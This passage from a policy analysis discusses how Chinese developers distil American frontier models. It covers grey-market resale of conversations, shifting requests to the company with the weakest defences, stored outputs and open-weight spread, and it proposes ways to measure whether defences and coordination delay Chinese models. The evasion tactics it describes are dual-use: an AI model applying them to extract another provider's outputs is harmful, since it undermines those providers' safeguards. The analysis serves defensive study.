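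These reports are among the few pieces of evidence on coordination, and they are discouraging. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If its members had coordinated effectively, distillers should have met similar resistance at all four companies. However, Google may have received useful warnings and needed time to act on them.

One company with weak defences can undo the gains made by the others. If a distiller collects 4 million answers from each of three companies, and two of them improve their defences enough to cut that number by 95 per cent, the distiller still gets 4.4 million answers. It can get back to 12 million if it moves all its requests to the third company. If the third company had made the same improvement, the distiller would get only 600,000. Coordination could therefore help a lot, even though it has achieved little so far.

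Distillers can also return to a company that has shut them out. After OpenAI disrupted the July campaign, it linked the core of the campaign to people working for Moonshot. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). Both models were released in October. The report fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra leaked its reasoning far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be much harder to distil.

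Some developers buy other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this harder to stop than direct collection. The requests come from ordinary customers doing real work, so the model's owner has no unusual traffic to detect. But the buyer has less control over the subjects and pays for many conversations that are useless for training.

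A developer can store the answers it has collected from an American model and use them to improve its own models without going back for more, as AsiaOne noted in discussing the Shanghai researchers' work with o1. So a defence that stopped all extraction today might take months to affect new Chinese models. Its effect would then grow as the stored answers fell further behind the best American models.

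Chinese developers can also learn from each other. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, argues in an analysis discussed by Just Security that a few laboratories extract American models' abilities and others then acquire them from those laboratories' open-weight models and published designs. A company could therefore benefit from Claude's answers without ever sending Claude a request. Penalties against named companies don't easily stop this spread, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

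Open-weight releases make partial success less valuable, so stopping the last distiller would do far more than stopping the first few. If the response stops four of five Chinese distillers and the fifth publishes a strong open-weight model, the other four can distill that model instead. They will still be somewhat behind, because they have to wait for its release and it probably has only some of the American model's capabilities.

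In the longer term, the response may encourage Chinese companies to become more self-reliant. Z.AI has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, although it is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe (Constantin). The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reported. If they were right, successfully blocking distillation might delay Chinese models in 2027 but improve Chinese research later.

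### What data would reveal an effect

A good test would compare how the time between model releases changed after a major defence, such as Anthropic's in October, at companies that rely heavily on answers from American models and at companies that rely on them less. If it grew from six months to nine in the first group and from six to seven in the second, the defence would have added about two months. The second group's extra month represents the delay that would have happened anyway, for instance because larger models take longer to train.

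Release dates alone could mislead, because a developer can release a minor update under a new name. Researchers would learn more by measuring how long each company takes to match a given American model on private tests. They could also compare skills within a single model. If safeguards are working, Chinese models should fall behind first in the skills that distillers targeted most, such as programming and tool use.

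Chip restrictions complicate any such comparison because the new rule took effect one day before OpenAI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. To separate the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare companies that rent similar amounts of computing power abroad but rely to different degrees on the outputs of American models. Moonshot and Z.AI allow a rough version of the opposite comparison, since US agencies accuse both of distillation but Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule. If only Moonshot slowed down in 2027, the chip rule would be the more likely cause.

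There may also be too few releases to detect a modest effect. Suppose each group has four companies, with one interval between releases before the defence and one after, and that these intervals normally vary by about two months either way. The estimated effect would have a standard error of two months, so a real delay of less than about four months would be hard to distinguish from chance. Major releases come about twice a year, so a clear answer could easily take until 2028.

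Grey-market prices would give a quicker sign. If safeguards are making Claude's answers scarce, the price transfer stations charge for them should rise relative to the price of Gemini's. Outsiders could collect these prices every week without help from AI companies. A rise would show that access had become harder, but not that Chinese models were worse as a result.

Measuring the effect of coordination would require records that only the American companies and the government have. For each campaign, researchers would need to know when one company warned another, and how long the distiller's accounts survived at companies that received the warning and at those that did not. SpaceXAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, could serve as a comparison if researchers allowed for differences in its defences. If warned companies closed the accounts after three days and the others after thirty,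 that would show that coordination was making distillation harder. Researchers could then check whether the Chinese models that followed lagged further behind American ones.
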